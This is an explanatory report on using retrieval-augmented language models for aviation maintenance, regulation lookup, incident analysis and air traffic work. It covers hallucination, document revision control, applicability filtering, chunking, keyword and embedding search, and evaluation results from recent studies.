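# Retrieval-augmented language models in aviation: making them reliable and testing them before use

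## What language models get wrong in aviation and what retrieval adds

A large language model (LLM) is trained on a large body of writing and generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Aviation has an obvious use for LLMs because so much of its work depends on maintenance manuals, operating procedures, regulations, directives and records. A technician could ask a question in ordinary language instead of searching thousands of pages. But an LLM on its own can produce a fluent answer that is false, that reflects a superseded document, or that nobody can trace to a source. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a controlled set of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model to answer from.

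### How a model produces an answer

An LLM handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for each token given all the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

p(w₁, …, w_T) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers, so that the model assigns a high probability to real text. To answer a question, the program repeatedly picks a likely next token and adds it to the text, without looking anything up. If training fixed a bolt's torque value firmly enough in the parameters, the program outputs the right number. Otherwise it outputs some other number, because a number with a unit normally follows such a question.

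Researchers call a false or unsupported statement by a model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain hallucination by comparing writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. They prove that a model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting. Models sort arbitrary facts worst, because no pattern links one fact to the next. In the paper's example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model with no further training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A torque value is a similar kind of fact, because general engineering knowledge narrows the plausible range but only the manual gives the number.

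Further training could in principle teach a model to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often does the reverse, because most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model tuned to such tests scores better by always answering.

Two other faults come from the same design. The parameters stop changing when training ends, so documents published later have no effect on the answers. *Building Trust in the Skies* (Iyengar, Tiselska and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of recent airworthiness directives, which are mandatory orders from an authority to correct an unsafe condition. The parameters also don't record which document each piece of information came from. If a user asks for a reference, the model generates one token by token, as it does any other text, and the regulation it names may not exist.

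*Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tests how much models know about aviation without access to documents, using 300 multiple-choice questions on ground operations, international standards and US rules. In the snapshot of 29 June 2026, the best of 44 models, GPT-5.5, scored 82.7%. Aviation professionals at a conference scored around 95%, though on a subset of the questions and under uncontrolled conditions. US regulations were the hardest large category, with an average failure rate of 53%. Brooker and Hughes treat this as an upper bound because some of the answers recorded as correct were wrong. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *CAMB*, found that models of that year answered 60–70% of multiple-choice questions on maintenance correctly.

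One question in *Pre-Flight* is about the safety cones that ground staff must place around a parked aircraft. Nearly every model chose a cone at each wingtip, which is common practice on the ramp. That answer is wrong for anyone working under the source manual, which makes a cone under the tail mandatory and leaves the others to recommendation or airline policy.

### Why work must follow the current document

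Aviation law restricts which maintenance methods technicians may use, rather than leaving the choice to their general knowledge. In the United States, the eCFR's *§ 43.13 Performance rules (general)* requires each person performing maintenance to use the methods in the manufacturer's current maintenance manual or its instructions for continued airworthiness, or other methods acceptable to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The British rule, the CAA's *M.A.401 Maintenance data*, permits "only applicable current maintenance data", which includes airworthiness directives. Under guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), an organisation must neither perform maintenance nor release it if the data is unavailable or not current. In what follows, approved data means the manuals, directives and other documents that a technician or crew may or must follow.

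As well as being current, the document must cover the specific aircraft being maintained. EASA notes that manufacturers of large aircraft usually customise maintenance data by model, configuration and modification, so two airliners of the same type can need different instructions. Applicability, or effectivity in the case of aircraft, is the set of aircraft, serial numbers, configurations or operations that an instruction covers. The CAA's *145.A.45 Maintenance data* uses a broader legal sense, in which data is applicable if it is relevant to any aircraft, component or process within a maintenance organisation's approval, so data can be applicable in this sense and still be wrong for the aircraft at hand.

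A technician cannot use a torque value generated from a model's parameters, even if it is correct, because they still have to find the value in the approved data. An assistant helps by getting them to the right page faster.

### Retrieval step by step

Suppose a technician asks what torque applies to the hydraulic pump's mounting bolts on a particular aircraft, and the manual gives one value for aircraft with a certain modification and another for aircraft without it.

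Before anyone asks a question, the developer splits the manual into passages, often called chunks. A passage can be a few paragraphs, a table or a page. *AviationGPT* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2023) used chunks of 500 tokens. Splitting by length is easy, but it can separate the pump's torque value from the line above it that limits the value to modified aircraft. In *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*, Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi (2026) avoided this by splitting a set of European drone rules by hand into one passage for each article or piece of official guidance.

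A separate, smaller model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The index stores each embedding with a pointer to the text and its place in the source, and should also record the revision and applicability. The controlled documents and their index together form the document store.

When the technician's question arrives, the system converts it into an embedding **q** and compares it with the embedding **v** of every passage, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

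similarity = (**q** · **v**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**v**‖)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and the system returns the k passages with the highest values. Many systems also match exact words, which helps with part numbers. Recall@k measures this step as the share of relevant passages that appear among the first k results. If both pump passages are relevant and only one is in the first five, recall@5 is 50%.

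The program then inserts the retrieved passages into the prompt, the text that the model receives, together with the question and an instruction to answer only from those passages. The model still generates one token at a time, but each prediction now depends on text that includes the torque value. A grounded answer is one in which the retrieved passages support every statement. If the passages are not enough to answer the question, perhaps because nobody has told the system whether this aircraft has the modification, the right output is an abstention, in which the system declines to answer and ideally names what is missing.

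Finally, the system cites the passages. The technician opens the manual at the cited page, checks the value and its applicability, and works from the manual. This is decision support, in which the system informs a qualified person who makes the decision and remains responsible for it.

The method and its name go back to Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a search component to a text generator and trained the two together, with 21 million passages of Wikipedia as the store. For a question x, their system weighs the answer y that each retrieved passage z would give by the probability that the search assigns to that passage:

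p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top k passages

Systems built since then often connect ready-made parts without joint training and use an ordinary prompt in place of the sum. In the experiment that matters most for aviation, a small one, Lewis and colleagues took 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the same model about them with an index from each date. With the matching index, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the wrong index, it got 12% or less right. Replacing the documents changed the answers without any retraining, but this also means that an out-of-date index gives out-of-date answers just as readily.

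Much of a maintenance manual consists of drawings and tables rather than running text. A vision-language model (VLM) takes both images and text as input and answers in text, so it can in principle read a wiring diagram, an exploded view of a pump or a scanned page. Immordino and colleagues left figures out of their document store and used a model to convert images of tables into text, because ordinary extraction tends to lose the link between a cell and its footnote. Models are still inconsistent at reading drawings. In an informal trial with an old airline route map, Brooker and Hughes found that models reliably identified the hub but struggled with questions that took several steps across the diagram, such as reading the schedule for a given weekday.

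### Retrieval compared with fine-tuning

The main alternative is fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model, here on aviation text. An early attempt was AviationGPT, from 2023. Wang and colleagues, at the US research organisation MITRE, trained the open LLaMA-2 and Mistral models further on 52 aviation books, about 750 technical reports and other documents, and then on some 150,000 instructions with answers. The paper reports a performance gain of more than 40% over hand-written rules in extracting runway names from 100 airport information messages. Accuracy rose from 39% with the rules to 94% with AviationGPT for arrival runways, and from 50% to 96% for departure runways. The messages in this task contain the answers, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model recalls facts. The team added a document store for factual questions because of hallucination.

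*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. It tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about events of 2024, which happened after the models were trained. With neither retrieval nor further training, the models scored 28–33%, little better than chance with four options. Further training on the raw text raised scores to 32–39%, and retrieval raised them to 65–75%. Training on question-and-answer pairs raised them most, to 81–88%.

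That last figure is the strongest evidence here for fine-tuning, but it would be hard to reproduce in a maintenance department. The training and test questions came from the same collection of events, so to do the equivalent, a department would have to write new questions and answers for every manual revision and train the model on them before the revision took effect. The trained model also output only a choice among the options, with no passage for anyone to check.

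Retrieval and fine-tuning differ most in how they handle updates. With retrieval, the document controller replaces the old revision and rebuilds its index entries, whereas each round of fine-tuning can damage what the model learned in earlier rounds. *RING* (2026), a study of training new documents into models, reports that accuracy under ordinary full fine-tuning fell from about 27% to about 12% as the number of added documents grew to 100,000. The study's own method stayed above 30%, so forgetting is not inevitable, but 30% accuracy is still too low for any operator to use.

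When a manufacturer withdraws a faulty revision of a manual, the controller can restore the earlier one in a document store without changing anything else. A fine-tuned model has no separable part that corresponds to a single manual, and returning to an earlier copy of the model also discards whatever else it has learned since. Retrieved passages are also easier to trace than changes in a model's parameters, because only the passages have page and revision numbers.

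*From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) argues for training facts into the model. Retrieved facts stay outside the model's parameters, so the model cannot combine them with the rest of its knowledge as it would facts from training. A model that decides when to search may also skip the search when it knows just enough to give a confident wrong answer. An aviation system can avoid the second problem by searching on every question. The first problem matters in troubleshooting, where an answer may draw on knowledge of several aircraft systems. For anything that must match approved data, though, keeping the facts outside the model is an advantage. Fine-tuning is still useful for a narrower purpose, teaching a model aviation's vocabulary and message formats.

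### Three ways retrieval can fail

Retrieval removes the dependence on old training data only if the right passage exists, reaches the model and is used as the basis for the answer. Any of these conditions can fail separately, and the technician may not notice because the answer may still state a torque value confidently and cite a source.

| Failure | In the pump example | How to recognise it | What to repair |
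|---|---|---|---|
| Passage absent from the store | Nobody loaded the revision that covers modified aircraft | A manual check of the store finds no such passage | The document set |
| Passage present but not found | The store holds it, but the search returns the passage for unmodified aircraft | The passage is missing from the prompt; adding it by hand corrects the answer | Splitting, indexing or search |
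| Passage found but misused | Both values are in the prompt and the model gives the wrong one | The passage is in the prompt and the answer is still wrong | The model, the prompt or the checks on the answer |

A missing passage is hard to notice because a plain top-k search always returns the k nearest passages, however distant they are. If the instruction for one pump is missing, the search is likely to return the instruction for a similar pump. Correct answers can also hide the gap. On one set of questions, the system built by Lewis and colleagues was still right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. A tester who marks only the final answers of a maintenance system will therefore pass some that have no support in the approved data.

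A retrieval miss occurs when the store holds the needed passage but the search fails to return it. Earlier evaluations reviewed by Immordino and colleagues attribute many incomplete or incorrect answers to retrieval rather than to the writing. Aviation text seems to make this worse. Zhang and colleagues found that embedding models were good at matching similar meaning but limited at retrieving the specific maintenance fact. Two pump instructions, for instance, may differ only in a modification number. A passage can also be lost after a successful search, when the program trims the results to fit the prompt. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts this separately as a packing failure, but it is grouped with retrieval misses here because the model never received the text.

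Retrieving more passages makes a miss less likely, but it improves answers only up to a point. In the same analysis, a larger k (the number of passages retrieved) brought the needed passage into the prompt more often, but answer quality peaked at a moderate k and then declined because the extra passages gave the model more wrong material to draw on.

Models can misuse retrieved passages in several ways. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) distinguishes misinterpretation, fabricated content, incomplete answers and failures to abstain. For the pump, examples would be taking the value from the wrong row, adding a tightening step that is not in the manual, leaving out an instruction to lubricate the threads, and giving a number when the passages contain none. Small models, which an operator might prefer because they run on its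 own computers, are especially prone to these errors. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) classified 2,588 wrong answers from four such models that had been given the correct passage. For the largest, with 7 billion parameters, 61% of these answers had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and another 24% were refusals even though the passage contained the answer. These percentages are shares of the wrong answers, so they do not measure how often such a model fails.

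Sorting failures automatically requires carefully chosen thresholds. *RAGExplorer* (2026), a diagnostic tool, runs a fixed series of checks on each wrong answer and assigns one main cause. It counts retrieval as sufficient once the search has found 70% of the evidence, because systems often answer correctly from part of it. In a maintenance task, the missing 30% might be the line on applicability, and the tool would then attribute the error to the model even though the search had failed to retrieve that line.

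## Deciding what the assistant may be used for

The harm from a retrieval failure depends on the task. If the search returns the instruction for the wrong pump, a technician may tighten the bolts to the wrong torque, and the aircraft then flies with that fault. An analyst sorting last year's incident reports has days to notice a similar mistake. The developer should therefore choose the task before choosing a model or preparing documents.

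Four questions help to compare possible uses. The first is what a wrong answer can cause, and whether a later check would catch it. The second is whether the user can compare the answer with its source, which requires a citation they can open and enough knowledge to recognise the right passage. The third is whether the user has time to read that passage. The fourth is whether an approved document contains the answer. If none does, the assistant should abstain.

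### Five uses compared

| Use | What a wrong answer can cause | Can the user check it against the source? | Time to check | Does an approved document contain the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing incident reports | Analysts miscount or overlook a hazard | Yes, in the report itself, but not for every one of thousands | Days or weeks | No; the evidence is in the report and the category is a judgement |
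| Looking up regulations | An operator plans a flight under the wrong rule | Yes, if the system cites the article | Usually hours or days | Yes for the wording, not always for how it applies |
| Finding maintenance instructions | A technician uses a wrong part, value or step | Yes, in the manual | Minutes, fewer when departure is near | Usually, but not for every fault |
| Supporting air traffic work | In planning, delay and extra work; in separating aircraft, a collision | In planning, partly, against traffic and weather data; in separation, not in time | In planning, minutes to hours; in separation, seconds | Yes for procedures, no for current traffic |
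| Advising a crew in flight | The crew takes a wrong action at a critical moment | Only if someone is free to open the checklist or manual | Seconds to minutes, sometimes longer in cruise | Often for foreseen faults, rarely for unusual combinations |

Individual errors matter least in incident analysis, because most conclusions rest on many reports. Repeated errors are more serious. If a model mislabels the same kind of event every time, it skews the totals even though no single report looks wrong. At a minimum, each label needs a link to the words in the report that support it, and experts need to check a random sample that includes reports the model set aside. Analysts shouldn't base safety decisions on the totals until they have estimated the error rate from that sample.

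Looking up regulations is a good use for retrieval because the rules are public text with numbered articles, and the user normally has time to read them. The main danger is that an exception or definition elsewhere in the rules reverses the answer, even though the cited article seems to support it. The assistant should quote the article with its jurisdiction and date, and a qualified person should decide how it applies to a particular operation.

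Maintenance technicians must work from current approved data, so the assistant may only help them find the right page. It needs the aircraft's serial number and modification status before it searches. If the manual does not cover a fault, the assistant should refer the technician to engineering staff or the manufacturer rather than propose its own repair.

In air traffic work, a language model may reasonably help to find a local procedure or draft a plan for review, but its output should not reach a controller as an instruction for separating aircraft. A traffic manager planning the afternoon's routes has time to compare a suggestion with the weather forecast and reject it. A controller keeping two aircraft apart has only seconds to act, and no document the model could retrieve records where the aircraft are.

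Advice to a crew needs the tightest limits. A radio recording from Half Moon Bay Airport in California, analysed in *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026), shows how little time a crew may have. One pilot turned towards the runway ahead of an aircraft already on final approach. Eleven seconds later the pilot on final approach warned that he might have to abandon the landing, and 18 seconds after that he reported seeing the other aircraft move away. Nobody could have opened and read a cited passage in that time. A crew in cruise may have an hour to choose a diversion airport, so the limit should depend on the phase of flight as well as on the user. Outside controlled experiments, the assistant should open the approved checklist and never compose one, and crews should use it only when their workload is low.

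Regulators grade AI systems on a related scale of how much authority passes from the person to the machine. The limits above apply even when the person keeps full authority.

### What studies of incident reports and traffic safety have measured

Incident reports attract this kind of research because they are long, written in free text and slow for analysts to read. Basil, in *Large Language Models for Aviation Safety*, says reviewing a single report can take up to five working days. He trained two small models, T5-Base and BART, to summarise reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a NASA collection of accounts by pilots, controllers and maintenance crews. He used 1,107 reports on airline flights between 2018 and 2024, 886 of them for training and 111 for testing.

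T5-Base did better than BART. Its summaries scored 0.357 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words they share with the reference summary on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.610 on embedding similarity. BART scored 0.300 and 0.602. Neither score measures factual accuracy. In one of Basil's examples, the reference summary described a Boeing 737-700 whose crew shut down an engine as its oil quantity fell. BART changed the aircraft to a 737-800, yet its summary received a higher similarity score (0.865) than the T5-Base summary (0.842), which had the right type.

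*Leveraging Generative Pre-Trained Large Language Models to Support Data-Informed Safety Decision Making* (2024) describes a more structured method, which the FAA has prototyped. The United States presented the paper to a regional safety group of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). In the prototype, a risk model sets out the events that can lead to an accident and the barriers that should stop them. Experts attach a true-or-false statement to each event and barrier. Given a report, the LLM labels the statements true or false one by one to trace a path through the risk model, and generates a justification for each label. Across thousands of reports, the paths show which barriers fail most often.

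The FAA tested the prototype by having another LLM-based tool write artificial reports from known paths, then comparing those paths with the ones the prototype found. Experts also reviewed a random sample of results. The paper gives no accuracy figures, so it is evidence for the method's design but not its performance.

The model made some errors repeatedly. It read the statements so literally that it counted aircraft on the runway as "vehicles on the runway" and the people inside them as people on the runway, which would inflate the count of two real hazards in every affected report. The model could also draw conclusions about whether a controller had noticed a problem when the report never mentioned a controller. The FAA recommends that organisations run a model on their own computers, even if it isn't the best available, because a supplier can change a public model without warning and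 so change the results.

Neither project describes using retrieval. The program gave the model the report directly as evidence. A document store could add category definitions, but it could not establish what happened in the incident.

Darrell and colleagues studied airports without a control tower, where pilots announce their positions to one another by radio. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the transcript of the Half Moon Bay recording, the weather report, the aircraft's tracks and an image of the chart, and it correctly identified the right-of-way violation. One case cannot establish an error rate, so they also built 100 artificial scenarios for the same airport. People with pilot experience reviewed every scenario and its label. Six scenarios became worked examples in the prompt, and the other 94 formed the test, with 63 dangerous and 31 normal. Six models received only the transcript and the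 weather report and had to label each scenario as dangerous or normal.

| Model | Dangerous scenarios missed (of 63) | False alarms (of 31 normal scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 (0%) | 10 (32.3%) |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1 (1.6%) | 2 (6.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 (3.2%) | 2 (6.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 6 (9.5%) | 0 (0%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 (9.5%) | 0 (0%) |
| Mistral-7B | 9 (14.3%) | 0 (0%) |

These results are good for short transcripts, but they overstate how well the models would do in real use. Darrell and colleagues tried six prompts on each model, and the table shows only the score with the best prompt, which they chose using the same 94 scenarios. The prompt mattered a great deal for Mistral-7B. It labelled 90% of scenarios correctly when it reasoned step by step without examples, but only 36% when six examples were added. Labelling every scenario dangerous would have scored 67%. GPT-5.4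 detected all 63 dangerous scenarios, but that is too few to rule out a true miss rate of up to about 5%.

Two-thirds of the test scenarios were dangerous, a far higher share than in normal traffic. If one situation in 100 were dangerous, Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 97 correct alarms and 640 false ones in 10,000 situations, so roughly seven alarms in eight would be false. An analyst reviewing flights afterwards could work through these alarms, but a pilot would probably learn to ignore them.

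This study did not use retrieval either. Its fixed prompt contained the definitions of the two labels and a few lines of traffic rules based on FAA guidance. The models also generated a one-sentence explanation, which Darrell and colleagues suggest a system could show directly to pilots. The tool would then be giving advice during the flight instead of analysis afterward, and there would be seconds instead of days to check its output. The study did not test that use.

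### What is in use in late 2026

News about AI in aviation often confuses announcements, trials and operational use. In an announcement, a company says what it intends to do. In a trial, selected users try a system under restrictions. In operational use, staff rely on the system in their ordinary work.

Airbus's agreement with the French AI company Mistral AI, signed on 28 May, is mainly an announcement (Airbus, 2026). Airbus will buy licences for all of Mistral's products, which it can run on its own computers or in trusted clouds. The two companies list possible areas of work, including automated production of technical documents, support for engineers during development and certification, and models on board aircraft for tasks such as recognising objects. Airbus says some of this work has begun but does not specify which, and it names no tool that technicians or airline crews already use.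 Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* still describes the initial applications as targets.

Writing technical documents is also a different task from answering questions about them. If a model drafts a maintenance instruction and the reviewers miss an error, the error becomes part of the approved data. A retrieval system would then retrieve the error, cite its source correctly and pass every test of whether its answers match their sources.

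The FAA's incident-mapping tool was a prototype when the United States presented it in November 2024. In early 2024, according to FedScoop's *MITRE researched air traffic language AI tool for FAA, documents show*, MITRE was handing the FAA another prototype, which transcribes and analyses conversations between pilots and controllers, for "potential operational implementation". That wording does not establish that anyone later used it.

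Products for private and light aircraft are further along. Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, counted more than a dozen companies developing AI for cockpits and found some products already on sale. The products he covers include PlaneDNA, which digitises and analyses maintenance records. Not all of them work with language; Daedalean's PilotEye, for example, uses cameras to detect hazards.

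KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* reports that dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers use Air Space Intelligence's Flyways AI to help with flight routes. That is a different task from answering questions from manuals, so Flyways is not a precedent for a system that does this.

None of these cases shows an airline, maintenance firm or authority relying on a language model to find maintenance instructions, look up regulations or advise crews. That is weak evidence that nobody does, because an organisation can run an internal tool without announcing it. A buyer who hears that airlines already use a product should ask which airlines, for which task, since when, and whether staff depend on it or are still trying it out.

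### SMART is an optimiser, not a language model

The most prominent AI project in American air traffic management is the FAA's Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), which Air Space Intelligence is building under a contract worth about $875 million. The FAA's fact sheet of the same name describes a planning system that uses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other constraints to predict where traffic will conflict and recommend routes and departure times. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

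This is the work of an optimiser, a program that searches for the best plan under a set of constraints. The fact sheet uses only the word "AI", but other accounts are more specific. In CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026), FAA chief Bryan Bedford describes competing suppliers applying machine learning to flight paths and building digital twins, or simulated copies, of the airspace. Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, says that SMART uses predictive rather than generative AI, but gives no source for this. A language model could still be part of the interface, but nothing in the published descriptions of SMART depends on one.

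Optimisers and language models need different evidence because they fail in different ways. An optimiser can fail because its weather forecast was wrong or because it saves fuel but crowds another sector. It does not misread passages or invent citations, as a language model can. SMART's results, good or bad, would therefore not show whether a language model can answer questions reliably. The quickest way to tell the programs apart is by their inputs and outputs. A system that turns schedules and weather data into a departure time is probably an optimiser, and one that turns a question into sentences is probably a language model.

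The FAA began limited use of SMART on 21 September 2026 at the three main airports around Washington. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* describes its purpose as cutting delays and cancellations, not improving safety. On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to all 22 centres that manage high-altitude traffic. Davis reports that, by the FAA's own figures, about 180 flights were rerouted in the Washington phase, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. FAA specialists review every recommendation, and local facilities can reject it.

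The nationwide extension came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. On 1 December, Bedford told a House subcommittee that the FAA was still validating the tool with airlines and had kept it separate from the systems controllers use. SMART is therefore best described as a nationwide trial.

The controllers' union told WWNO in September that it had taken no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART (*Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026). When a subcommittee member asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand, Bedford named none. An operator testing a maintenance assistant can avoid this problem by writing down, before the trial starts, which results would justify wider use and which would end the trial.

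## Preparing the documents and finding the right passage

After choosing a task, the developer builds the document store. If the store holds two versions of an instruction, some searches will return the wrong one.

### Choosing which documents to include

The document store for a maintenance assistant should hold little besides the approved data for the task, usually the manufacturer's manuals, the airworthiness directives and service bulletins that affect them, and the operator's approved procedures. One person or department should be responsible for each document, obtain it from its official source and withdraw it when it lapses.

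Training slides, emails and the assistant's own earlier answers should be kept out of the searchable collection. They often restate the manual in everyday words, and nobody corrects them when the manual changes. An embedding search may even rank them above the manual, because a technician's question tends to be worded more like a colleague's email than a manual.

Maintenance records and incident reports should be indexed separately from the manuals. A record that a mechanic tightened the pump bolts to 25 N·m describes one job on one aircraft, and the mechanic may have used the wrong torque. If the record and the manual share an index, the search ranks both by similarity alone and can rank the record above the manual.

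For each document, the document controller should record its number, its revision, the date it takes effect, what it replaces and which aircraft it covers. The indexing program then copies these fields to every passage from that document. The fields catch honest mistakes but not deliberate alterations, which need other defences.

### Revisions and applicability

Similarity search is poor at telling an old rule from its replacement. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose time limit changes from 30 days to 60. A question about the limit is almost equally similar to both versions, because it contains neither number and the versions are otherwise identical.

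The hydraulic pump example, with invented values, shows how this can affect maintenance. Suppose the technician's aircraft has the modification, and revision 15 of the manual lowered the torque for modified aircraft from 31 to 28 N·m. Someone loaded revision 15 without removing revision 14, so the store holds four passages about the same bolts.

| Passage | Revision | Aircraft covered | Torque | Right for this aircraft today? |
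|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | Without the modification | 25 N·m | No, superseded and for other aircraft |
| B | 14 | With the modification | 31 N·m | No, superseded |
| C | 15 | Without the modification | 25 N·m | No, for other aircraft |
| D | 15 | With the modification | 28 N·m | Yes |

If the search returns passage B, the assistant answers "31 N·m" and cites the manual, the task and the page. The technician opens the page, finds 31 N·m there, and over-tightens the bolts. If the search returns passage C, the citation leads to a current page, but the technician leaves the bolts too loose. A test that only compares answers with their cited passages would pass both answers, because each matches its passage.

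In *VersionRAG*, Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) measured how often ordinary retrieval makes this kind of error. They wrote 100 questions about 34 files of software documentation and change logs, many of them successive versions of the same document. Ordinary retrieval gave the model the five passages most similar to the question, whatever their version. With these passages, DeepSeek-R1 70B correctly answered 58% of all the questions and 55% of the 20 questions about the content of a particular version.

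Their own system stores the version with each passage and, when a question concerns one version, searches only that version's text. It answered 90% of all the questions correctly, including all 20 about a particular version. Because the test had only 20 such questions and used software documentation, the gap may be a different size for maintenance manuals. The same problem should still occur there, because successive revisions of a manual also repeat most of their text.

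Accuracy rose from 53% to 79% with GPT-4o Mini, but only from 47% to 55% with Llama 3 8B, the smallest of the three models tested. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that the same model also had to read the version number from the first pages of each file and work out from the question which version the user meant. An aviation operator doesn't need a model for either task, because the document controller already knows the revision and the aircraft's records show its serial number and modifications.

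The safest way to handle revisions is to keep only current text in the index that technicians search. The controller builds a new index with the new revision, checks it, and switches to it when the revision takes effect. Adding new passages to the live index one by one would mix revisions until the update was finished. Old revisions can go into an archive for investigators, who may need to know what the manual required on the day of an earlier repair.

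A temporary revision may alter one page of a manual while the others stay in force, and an airworthiness directive may add a requirement that the manual does not yet include. The controller therefore has to record replacements for individual pages or tasks as well as for whole documents. If a directive affects a task, the system should always retrieve the two together, because a search for the task alone may not find the directive.

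Applicability works best as a filter that runs before the search. The system first selects the passages that are in force and cover the aircraft, and only then ranks them:

eligible passages = {p : p is in force today and p covers this aircraft}

results = the k eligible passages most similar to the question

Filtering after the search is riskier. If the manual has pump instructions for a dozen configurations, the five most similar passages may all be for other aircraft. Filtering then removes all five, and the assistant abstains even though the right passage is in the store. Relying on the model to account for the applicability line is riskier still, because models sometimes misuse the passages they receive.

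The filter can also cause errors. If someone enters the wrong range of serial numbers for a task, the filter excludes the correct instruction from searches for every affected aircraft, and improving the search will not bring it back. A blank range is just as much of a problem, because the program must treat the passage as covering either every aircraft or none. The indexing program should reject any passage without a range and send it back to the controller.

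### Splitting documents without losing their conditions

A maintenance task usually begins with warnings and conditions that apply to all the steps below. If the program splits the manual every 500 tokens, the warning to release hydraulic pressure may end up in one passage and the instruction to remove the pump in the next. A question about removing the pump matches the second passage best. The assistant then gives the right steps, cites them correctly and leaves out the warning.

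Tables can lose information in a similar way. A torque table may give 28 N·m with an asterisk, and the footnote may limit that value to lubricated threads. If the footnote ends up in another passage, the model receives the value without the condition. A table split across two passages can also lose its column headings, so that nothing shows whether a value is in newton-metres or inch-pounds.

Many systems let neighbouring passages overlap, but the overlap is usually short. Huwiler and colleagues used an overlap of 50 tokens for passages of 512. That can keep a sentence whole when the split falls in the middle of it, but it is too short to reliably keep a warning in the same passage as a step that comes 300 tokens later.

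It is better to split documents along their own structure. A passage can be one task or subtask, with the task title, the applicability line and the warnings repeated at the top. A table should stay whole, with its title, headings, units and footnotes. If a task is too long for one passage, the system can search its parts separately and give the model the whole task when any part matches. This takes up more of the prompt, so fewer tasks fit. Drawings may contain little usable text, so searching page images may work better for them.

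Researchers at the Civil Aviation Flight University of China measured the effect of splitting documents by their structure in *A Retrieval-Augmented Generation Method for Question Answering on Airworthiness Regulations* (2025). They used airworthiness standards for transport aircraft, in which many clauses have nearly the same wording for different systems. They made each clause a unit, with its interpretation and acceptable means of compliance as parts beneath it. Every passage kept its clause number and its path through the document. They included the chapter path and the name of the regulation in the embedding, so identical sentences under different headings had different embeddings.

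For the test, a DeepSeek model drafted 14,752 questions from the clauses. The team then made the wrong options harder to spot, and three airworthiness experts corrected the questions and kept 4,688. Each question had one correct answer and a link to the clause that contained it.

With a plain embedding index, the system answered 42.32% of the questions correctly. Splitting by clause and adding the path raised this to 60.19%. The team made the two changes together, so the result does not show which one mattered more. Together they raised accuracy more than the later improvements to the search did, and an operator could make both without changing the model.

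### Keyword search and embedding search

Technicians already search electronic manuals by keyword. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (2026) cites an estimate that they spend 20 to 40 percent of their time looking for information in the manual, and adds that keyword results can still take a lot of scrolling. This is partly because a simple search shows every page containing the word without ranking the pages.

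BM25 is the standard way to rank keyword results. It gives a passage D a score for the question Q by adding up a contribution from each term t that they share. Immordino and colleagues, who use it in their assistant for drone rules, compute it as follows:

BM25(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, D) · (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, D) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |D| / L)]

f(t, D) is the number of times term t occurs in passage D, |D| is the passage's length and L is the average passage length. The constants k₁ and b control how much repetition and length matter, respectively. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare terms more weight.

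A common form of the IDF is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)) for a term that occurs in n of N passages. In a store of 10,000 passages, a part number found in three of them has a weight of 7.96, while the word "torque", found in 4,000, has a weight of 0.92. One match on the part number therefore counts nearly nine times as much as one match on "torque".

The rest of the formula limits the effect of repetition and adjusts for passage length. With k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the defaults in one widely used program, it multiplies a term's weight by 1 if the term occurs once in a passage of average length, and by only 1.74 if it occurs ten times. For a single occurrence in a passage twice the average length, the multiplier is 0.84, because a longer passage is more likely to contain the term by chance.

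This makes BM25 well suited to part numbers, fault codes and task numbers. It treats two part numbers that differ by one digit as different terms. An embedding model splits them into fragments, most of which they share, so their embeddings can be almost identical. BM25 can lose this advantage if the program splits part numbers at the hyphens, because the pieces may match unrelated parts. The index should therefore also store each number whole.

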